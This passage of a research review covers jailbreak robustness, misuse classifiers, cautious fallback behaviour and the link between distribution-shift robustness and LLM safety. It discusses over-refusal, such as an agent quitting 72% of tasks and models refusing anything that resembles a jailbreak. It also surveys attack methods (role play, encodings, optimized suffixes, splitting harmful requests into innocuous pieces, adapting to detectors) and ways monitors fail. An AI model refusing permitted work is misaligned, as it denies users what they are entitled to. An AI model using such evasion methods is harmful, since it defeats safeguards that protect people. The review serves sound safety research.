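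Disagreement can also help identify individual mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to measure how improbable the words in the first model's answer were. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that confidence scores learned from agreement stayed more accurate than a model's token probabilities when the language of the questions changed. Both studies concern factual or mathematical answers, whose correctness does not depend on a policy.

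### Identically trained models fail differently

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's weaknesses predict those of another trained on the same data. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced 150 models of about a billion parameters each.

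The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. They then compared models prompt by prompt, correcting the correlations for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Correlation | Best attack on one is also best on the other | Prompts that reliably break one also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
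| Data only | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

"Reliably" means at least nine times in ten. Repeating the pretraining was far more likely to change which attack worked best than repeating the safety training was. Also changing the pretraining data made only a small further difference.

When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from the same seed on their own hardware, the two new models correlated at only 0.851 with each other, so the random seed itself was not responsible. Tiny differences in how graphics processors perform the same calculations were apparently enough to give the models different weaknesses.

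One model's test results are therefore a poor guide to which attack most threatens its siblings. If one attack succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on the first model, the order reversed on a sibling from a different pretraining run 25.3% of the time. But the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke such a sibling about 93% as often, so a strong jailbreak found on one model is a reason to worry about the others, though failing to find one is weaker evidence that they are safe.

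Pretraining data explained about 49% of the variation in how often models failed, and the particular pretraining run explained another 32%. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the opposite order from the full set of models in 23.4% of cases. A developer who switches to a seemingly safer dataset after one such comparison may be responding to chance.

These results also matter for estimating accuracy from agreement between models. Repeating the safety training changed only the order of the examples, and this was one of the kinds of variation that did not make fine-tuned models' mistakes differ enough. Separately pretrained models would be more informative but take far more compute. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for each run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

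They found similar gaps in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but tested no model with more than a billion. Their automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. Human labels for four of the models still showed that models from the same pretraining run were more alike.

### Safety before and during an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tests each system twice so that its ordinary safety and its resistance to attack don't get mixed up. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. They first submitted the requests as written and then inside known kinds of jailbreak. The difference is the resilience gap:

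$$\text{gap}=\text{unsafe rate under attack}-\text{unsafe rate at baseline}.$$

This resembles the gap between loss on *Q* and loss on *P*, with *Q* now chosen by attackers. Across all systems and hazards, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The results for individual hazards varied:

| Hazard | Baseline | Under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
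| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Unsafe rates on plain requests only weakly predicted unsafe rates under attack, with a correlation of about 0.5 across all eleven hazards. Models refused plain requests about violent crime more reliably than any others, but their unsafe rate for that hazard under attack was close to average. The baseline rates are rough, since a rate of 1.56% is only three unsafe answers out of 192.

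The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The automatic evaluator may also have misjudged their answers.

The evaluator is a serious weakness. On 859 answers labeled by people, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. If it had made the same errors throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe system would have had an unsafe rate of 37.9%, about twice the rate the benchmark measured under attack. Its error rates on the benchmark's own answers must therefore have been different, but they are unknown. The labeled answers came from only 15 requests and a different set of systems,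 so the evaluator itself faced a distribution shift. Comparisons between hazards or systems are more reliable than the absolute figures, but only if the evaluator makes similar errors on all of them.

### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Some companies that run misuse classifiers have promised their customers that no person will read their conversations, so they can't check the classifiers' decisions by hand. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained or prompted a second model to estimate whether each decision is right. Given an input *x* and a classifier's decision *ŷ*, it estimates

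$$P(y=\hat y\mid x,\hat y),$$

where *y* is the correct label. The Microsoft researchers used 13 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving one out at a time. As a baseline they took the assumption that the classifier is always right, which is correct exactly as often as the classifier is. The last three columns show how many percentage points each kind of second model gained over that baseline, with the best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.4:

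| Misuse classifier | Its accuracy | GPT-5.4 with examples | Fine-tuned Phi-4 14B | Small network on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +14.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 | +8.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +1.2 |

The gains were uneven. With Qwen3Guard, the best GPT-5.4 version beat the baseline on only 6 of the 13 datasets, and a fine-tuned Llama model did worse than the baseline on average.

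These figures may reflect GPT-5.4's own skill as a misuse classifier more than an ability to predict mistakes. When a decision has only two possible values, calling it wrong amounts to choosing the other value. A model that correctly labels 84% of Granite Guardian's decisions as right or wrong is therefore equivalent to a misuse classifier with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4 is much larger than Granite Guardian and may be better at recognizing attacks. If so, a company that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every request could use it as the classifier.

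The estimates are more useful for ranking decisions than as probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues compared models' confidence with how often they were right, and even the best of the models that gave probabilities was off by about 21 points on average. But the decisions it rated higher were usually more likely to be correct. The researchers could reduce the error rate to 10% by keeping only the highest-rated decisions, but these made up only 24% to 36% of the total, depending on the classifier. The rest would have to go to a stronger system. A company would also have to choose the cutoff without labels from its own traffic, so it couldn't be sure of a 10% error rate.

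### Acting cautiously on unfamiliar inputs

Ranking decisions by reliability is useful only if the unreliable ones are then handled sensibly. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that AI systems should detect when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, then ask for help or fall back on a safe action. Plaut argues that no training set can cover everything a system will encounter, and that what it does cover can leave the right action undetermined. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way, its training is consistent with both breaking the vase and avoiding it. Supervising every action becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, so Plaut wants each system to request supervision when it needs it.

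Plaut and colleagues proved that this can work in principle. Let *R*<sub>T</sub> be the reward an agent loses over *T* steps compared with a human mentor, and *N*<sub>T</sub> the number of times it asks the mentor for help. Their algorithm guarantees that

$$\frac{R_T}{T}\to 0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{N_T}{T}\to 0,$$

even if some mistakes are irreversible. The agent eventually performs about as well as the mentor while asking for help ever more rarely. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a situation is to those it has seen, and that what it learned in one situation applies to similar ones. A second result replaces the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, but requires that rewards not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar.

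Detecting unfamiliarity in practice is harder. In work that began with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), researchers used a video game in which the agent is meant to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the wall. Using standard methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs to decide when the agent should ask for help worked no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked somewhat better, as did a small fixed chance of asking at every step, which mostly leads to requests from agents that have been stuck for a while.

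Instructions can make language models more cautious without a separate detector. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The users meant no harm, but their requests left out something important. Telling the models to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

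Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. Its helpfulness score was already low, at 1.05, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were likely to go wrong. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be useless. The effect depended on the model. GPT-4o lost 0.31 points of helpfulness, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Plaut notes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the option to quit from the effect of the general reminder to be careful.

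### Most unusual requests are harmless

A system that treats unfamiliar requests as suspect will mostly inconvenience legitimate users with unusual requests, who may include chemists or people writing in Tajik. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a detector flags 2% of requests as unfamiliar. Even if it flags every harmful request, only one flagged request in 200 is harmful.

Whether caution is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the share of flagged requests that are harmful, *h* the harm that caution prevents in each of those cases, and *c* its cost to each harmless user. Caution is worthwhile if

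$$p\,h>(1-p)\,c.$$

With *p* at 1 in 200, *h* has to be more than 199 times *c*. A refusal would rarely meet that condition outside areas such as weapons, but a milder response might, such as sending the request to a larger classifier, which takes some computation and adds a short delay. The objection is therefore much stronger against refusing unfamiliar requests than against examining them more closely.

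Some models may already be refusing too readily. If the negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark come from models that refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, those models would also refuse harmless requests written in the same style, as Claude v1.3 did with role play. The benchmark contained only harmful requests, so it could not detect this. Maple and colleagues suggest testing whether models refuse because of a request's style or its hazard.

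### Harmful requests can look ordinary

The other objection is more damaging to Plaut's proposal as a safeguard against misuse. The models in the MLCommons benchmark gave unsafe answers to 11% of plainly worded requests, which no detector of unusual wording would flag. Among the jailbreaks, role play and templates had the highest average success rate, at 35.7%, while encodings and other surface changes to the text mostly succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. The strangest-looking attacks were among the least successful, though some may have failed only because the model could not decode them.

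Attackers would also adapt to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the Purple Problem, the filter against unnatural text looked perfect until researchers adapted their attacks to it. Harmful requests would not look unusual if they were split into innocuous pieces or worded as a legitimate user would word them.

Asking for help is also less useful when the user is the threat. Bonagiri and colleagues' agents worked for well-meaning people who could have provided the missing detail, and Plaut's theorem assumes a mentor who knows what to do. An attacker who is asked to explain a suspicious request will give an innocent purpose, so the system would have to consult someone else. Where companies have promised that nobody will read their customers' conversations, it can only consult another model, which has its own blind spots.

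## Do gains in robustness carry over to safety?

Making a model more robust to natural shifts does not reliably make it harder to misuse. Some techniques reduce both kinds of failure, but researchers have trained against each separately and have rarely checked whether success on one helps with the other. The clearest sign that one gain can build on another comes from models that read images, which longer reasoning protects better if developers have already trained them to withstand attacks.

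### Comparing many models

One way to look for a connection is to check whether, across many existing models, the ones that handle difficult inputs well also resist jailbreaks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the data for such a comparison in *Safetywashing*, to find out which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

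They first gave each language model a capability score. Let *B* be a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, with every column rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis finds the weights *v*, with a total length of 1, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The capability score of model *i* is that sum:

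$$\text{capability}_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j.$$

For the 26 chat models in the study, this single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 tests. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For image classifiers they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. These are the results for robustness, with higher scores always meaning more robust:

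| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 0.979 |
| ANLI | Inference questions written to fool earlier language models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of questions with stronger word changes | 0.458 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Harmful requests in known formats | −0.314 |
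| Jailbreaks written by a model | Harmful requests that another model rephrased | −0.428 |
| Jailbreaks from a gradient-based search | Harmful requests with optimized text added | −0.284 |
| Altered ImageNet pictures | Small pixel changes chosen to cause errors | −0.418 |

The average correlation between two ability tests was 0.675, so ANLI tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Scores on the altered questions in AdvGLUE correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the unaltered originals, at 0.617, so the alterations seem to have added little to what the originals measured.

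The ImageNet-A result is another case of accuracy on the line, the pattern that effective robustness is meant to correct for. All 63 image classifiers in this comparison were adversarially trained, so the near-perfect correlation applies to one family of models and does not contradict CLIP's large lead over conventional classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy.

The negative correlations for jailbreaks are less certain than the positive ones. With 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would fall between -0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of cases, and two of the three jailbreak correlations are within that range. The attacks were also fixed prompts developed on other models. Some of the weaker chat models may have looked safe because they could not follow a complicated prompt, as happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo was given encoded requests.

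Ren and colleagues do not report how ANLI and the jailbreak tests correlate with each other, but their figures limit what the answer can be. If two rankings correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other must lie between

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

For ANLI and the human-written jailbreaks, this gives a range from −0.81 to +0.29. So among these chat models, doing well on ANLI's difficult questions was associated with at most slightly better resistance to these jailbreaks, and possibly with much worse resistance.

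### Capability and jailbreaks in newer models

The chat models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the comparison with newer models. Their capability score is the average of a model's results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They measured jailbreak resistance with 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, each in three published jailbreak formats. They had first tried a single format, but half of the models refused every request, so those models could not be ranked against each other.

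For 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was +0.08. When the researchers added 20 more models, it rose to +0.34, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60. The increase could be due to chance, since the interval for the change runs from −0.14 to +0.69. These figures are hard to compare with the negative correlations from 2024 because the models and attacks differed, but they don't support the idea that more capable models are always easier to jailbreak.

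The developer mattered more than capability. Among the more capable models, resistance scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is safest. Across all models, Mistral-Large scored 0.09, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached 0.98 or 0.99. After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between seven developers accounted for about 57% of the remaining variation in the models' ranks. Developers differ in how much safety training they do and in what they count as harmful, but the researchers measured neither, so the audit doesn't show which practices explain the differences in scores.

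Among models from the same developer, more capable models resisted jailbreaks better at OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen (correlations between +0.64 and +0.80) and worse at Google, Meta and Mistral (−0.40 each). The last three had only four models each, too few to establish a trend.

Different safety tests also ranked the models differently. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, at 0.89 (higher is safer), but resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions. GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of them but scored 0.42 on AgentHarm. After adjustment for capability, jailbreak resistance correlated with AgentHarm scores at +0.72 and with InjecAgent scores at +0.21, and the latter could easily be chance. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test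 both score compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is unsurprising.

AgentHarm has a weakness that matters here, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the weakest models in the group and may owe part of its high score to incompetence. A third test, R-Judge, has a different flaw. It asks models to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, and its main score, F1, rewards a model for flagging everything. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

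$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, so a model that labels every case unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. An intervention that only made a model more likely to label cases unsafe could therefore raise its F1 score, just as over-refusal can lower an attack success rate.

The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records that a model labeled correctly was −0.64, but it changed to +0.02 with 18 models. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

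### What a correlation leaves out

Even a precise correlation across models would not tell a developer what will happen after a change to one model. Suppose that a model's resistance to jailbreaks, *S*, depends on its capability *C* and on the safety training it received, *D*:

$$S=aC+D.$$

Here *a* is the effect of raising capability while leaving safety training alone. A researcher who fits a straight line through many models will estimate a slope of

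$$a+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$$

instead. If each unit of capability adds 0.2 to resistance, but developers of more capable models happen to do less safety training, by 0.2 per unit, the slope is zero and capability appears not to matter. If they do more safety training, the slope exaggerates the effect of capability. The large differences between developers suggest that the second term is substantial.

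Capability also differs from robustness. Neither study compared the effective robustness of a set of models with their resistance to jailbreaks, and the ImageNet-A and jailbreak results in *Safetywashing* come from entirely different models. To find out whether a gain in robustness improves safety, researchers have to measure the same model's safety before and after making it more robust.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Adversarial training rarely made image classifiers more robust to natural distribution shifts, but averaging weights preserved both CLIP's robustness and chat models' refusals.

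### One method, trained twice

*At the Edge of Understanding* comes closest to a direct test, because it applies the same method to jailbreaks and to a natural shift. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, having noticed that unusual inputs activate more features than normal. Typos do this and also reduce accuracy. With a typo in 5% of the words in each question, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano's fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typos.

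Jailbreaks that worked on Llama also activated more features than those that failed. Of the 100 features most closely associated with success, the average successful jailbreak activated 10.2 and the average failed one 5.3. Choosing features by their association with success guarantees some difference, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features in total. This fits Raghunathan's view that the requests that defeat refusal training are those that look least familiar to the model.

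The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to remove the difference. Let *z*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) be the features at the end of prompt *x*, and *z̄* their average over jailbreaks that the original model refused. For jailbreaks that had succeeded, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{successful}}\,\lVert z_\theta(x)-\bar z\rVert^2.$$

They used 8,012 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, for this training. The attack success rate fell from 46% to 7% on 1,988 other prompts from the same collection, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate misuse classifier, flagged 48.3% of the same kind of prompts.

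The method blocked 90.4% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. The rest would account for about 4.4 points of the attack success rate after training, so the remaining 2.6 points must come from prompts that the original model had refused. If so, training made the model comply with roughly one in twenty of those prompts.

For the natural shift, the researchers trained new weights on 5,000 pairs of passages, each pair consisting of a clean text and an error-ridden speech transcript of it. The two experiments thus produced two different modified models, and the study reports results for each only on its own kind of shift:

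| Trained on | Jailbreaks that succeed | Correct answers on noisy transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 46% | 49.45% |
| Jailbreaks | 7% | not reported |
| Speech transcripts | not reported | 58.33% |

Filling in the two missing cells would show, without any new training, whether robustness to one shift brings robustness to the other. If the model trained on transcripts also refused more jailbreaks, that would be the best evidence so far that the two kinds of robustness share a cause.

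Gains in robustness may transfer little to safety, because the two experiments train toward different targets. Training on transcripts makes the features of garbled text resemble those of clean text, so the model learns to treat an unfamiliar input like a familiar one, which does not teach it to refuse anything. In the jailbreak experiment, the target is the average of failed jailbreaks, which are themselves unusual prompts, so the model learns to treat prompts it would have answered like prompts it would have refused.

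The jailbreak result is also in-distribution, since the training and test prompts come from the same collection. The study reports no attacks adapted to the new model, so 7% is best read as the rate for familiar jailbreaks.

### Accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection

A fine-tuning method can improve accuracy on one shifted dataset while making a model less reliable in other ways. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2022) tested this in *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization* with LP-FT, which trains a classifier's head before the whole network. They use "safety" to mean how well a classifier copes with corrupted images, whether its confidence is accurate, and whether it can recognize inputs that belong to none of its classes. Their definition does not include misuse.

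Confidence matters because a system has to know when it is likely to be wrong before it can act cautiously. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. With *C* for the model's confidence, the calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[\big(P(\text{right}\mid C=c)-c\big)^2\big]}.$$

A model that is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.2.

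The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on similar photographs from another collection, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, and on anomalies such as random noise, textures and house numbers. The last column gives the AUC for telling anomalies from ordinary images:

| Method | Accuracy, other collection | Accuracy, corrupted images | Calibration error | Anomaly detection |
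|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 81.9% | 69.1% | 0.170 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.137 | 1.00 |
| LP-FT | 86.6% | 69.0% | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning, varied images | 87.1% | 78.7% | 0.082 | 1.00 |
| LP-FT, varied images | 89.3% | 77.1% | 0.119 | 0.83 |
| LP-FT, varied images and adversarial head | 92.2% | 80.1% | 0.090 | 0.95 |

LP-FT had the best accuracy of the first three methods on the other collection, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. But it was the worst calibrated of the three, and it was 5.7 points worse than full fine-tuning on corrupted images. Corruption is a distribution shift, so the benefit of LP-FT did not extend even to all shifts in the inputs.

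More varied training reduced the trade-off. In the fourth and fifth rows, the researchers randomly altered the training images while fine-tuning the whole network. In the last row, they also used a form of adversarial training for the head, which finds the small change to an image's features that most alters the classifier's prediction, then trains the head to keep the prediction stable. This combination had the best accuracy under both shifts, but full fine-tuning on varied images was slightly better calibrated and better at detecting anomalies.

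The study used one small network and one adapted dataset, and a perfect score of 1.00 suggests that the anomalies were easy to spot. Still, it suggests that a developer who chooses a misuse classifier's training method by accuracy on a new source of prompts may get a classifier whose scores are a worse guide to when it is wrong, which makes its threshold harder to set.

The choice of measure can hide such a loss. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy across 44 image classifiers. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.985 with it. For a model's chosen answer, an expected squared error of the Brier kind splits into two parts:

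$$\mathbb{E}_C\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_C\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big],\qquad p_c=P(\text{right}\mid C=c).$$

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration error. The second part shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, even if its calibration does not improve. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score after a gain in accuracy alone.

### Does size make a model harder to attack?

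Larger models are usually more accurate on shifted data, so they might also resist attacks better. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. This let them include very small models, which can do these tasks but can't reliably refuse harmful requests.

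Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

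Larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were better than smaller ones at resisting attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack. When the researchers trained the classifiers on attacks, the attacks' success rates on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total.

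In the same study, all the attacks used in training added text at the end of the input. When the researchers put the added text slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the very beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size. Protection therefore extended further from the training attacks in larger models, but it still had a limit. This is close to what Raghunathan's thesis predicts, and the researchers had fixed the distance from the training attacks before counting the failures.

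Attackers can also spend more. Let *D* be the computation spent on training against attacks and *A* the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For each model size, the results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

Doubling the defender's computation multiplies the attacker's by 2<sup>*s*</sup>, which is less than two. If *s* were 0.5, the attacker would need only 41% more. But attacks on larger models require more computation to begin with, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. They tested only models much smaller than today's largest, and their attacks searched for a new text for each input, which an attacker with a reusable jailbreak doesn't need to do.

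Image models benefit more steadily from size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average error rate under a mixture of alterations fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average includes ordinary corruptions and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, so it partly measures natural robustness.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models keep more of their ability when their safeguards fail, so greater ability also makes those failures more serious.

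### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers can use more computation on a suspicious request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned when attacked. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also makes these models more accurate in general.

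The clearest results come from tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text inside a marked section, where the attacker could write almost anything. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained instructions to output a particular word. Like the Purple Problem, these tasks let researchers distinguish a failure to follow a rule from a disagreement about what the rule means.

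Results were mixed with real misuse requests. When another model kept rewording harmful requests, its success rate did not always fall as the target reasoned for longer. Often it found a wording for which the policy did not clearly forbid an answer, and longer reasoning can't resolve that ambiguity. For example, a request for help with plagiarism can produce general information that some human judges consider harmful and others do not.

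Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it must separate instructions from other material in its prompt, a safety policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and it must apply the policy to cases outside its training distribution. They claim that reasoning helps with the last of these, which is the problem of distribution shift. Reasoning alone is not enough, because the model must also know the policy. The reasoning models Yong and Bach studied could identify harmful requests and still reasoned their way to answering them.

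Images were harder to defend. Pictures altered to fool a different company's model fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time when it used the most reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that this is because reasoning can help a model follow a rule about an unusual input only if the model understands the parts of that input. The more its training data resembled those parts, the better it understands them. Extra reasoning should then help most in models that are already robust.

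The researchers tested this on three models that answer questions about images, which had received no adversarial training, a moderate amount and a great deal, respectively. Under attack, their average accuracy on four tests was about 1%, 20% and 62%. The researchers then added misleading text to a picture, told each model to ignore text in the image, and altered the pixels to make the model repeat the text. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's words. The instruction to ignore text raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model, but made almost no difference for the second. The attack on the first model succeeded despite the instruction.

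In a further experiment, InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, gained little from longer reasoning on altered pictures. The researchers then made the model more robust by adversarially fine-tuning only the part that processes images, and the same additional reasoning improved its accuracy much more. Less robust models also benefited from extra computation when a weaker attack left the pictures looking more like ordinary ones.

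Because these experiments changed one thing at a time, they are better evidence that robustness carries over to safety than any correlation across models. They show that robust perception can make a rule easier to follow under attack. But the tasks involved recognizing objects and ignoring misleading text, and the added robustness came from training on attacks instead of natural shifts. If the explanation also holds for text, a model that fails to recognize a harmful request in Tajik would need better training in Tajik before longer reasoning could help much.

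*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models such as Qwen3. But when an attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust, plausibly because a longer text has more places where harmful details can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. A developer can hide a model's reasoning from users only if the model is not downloadable.
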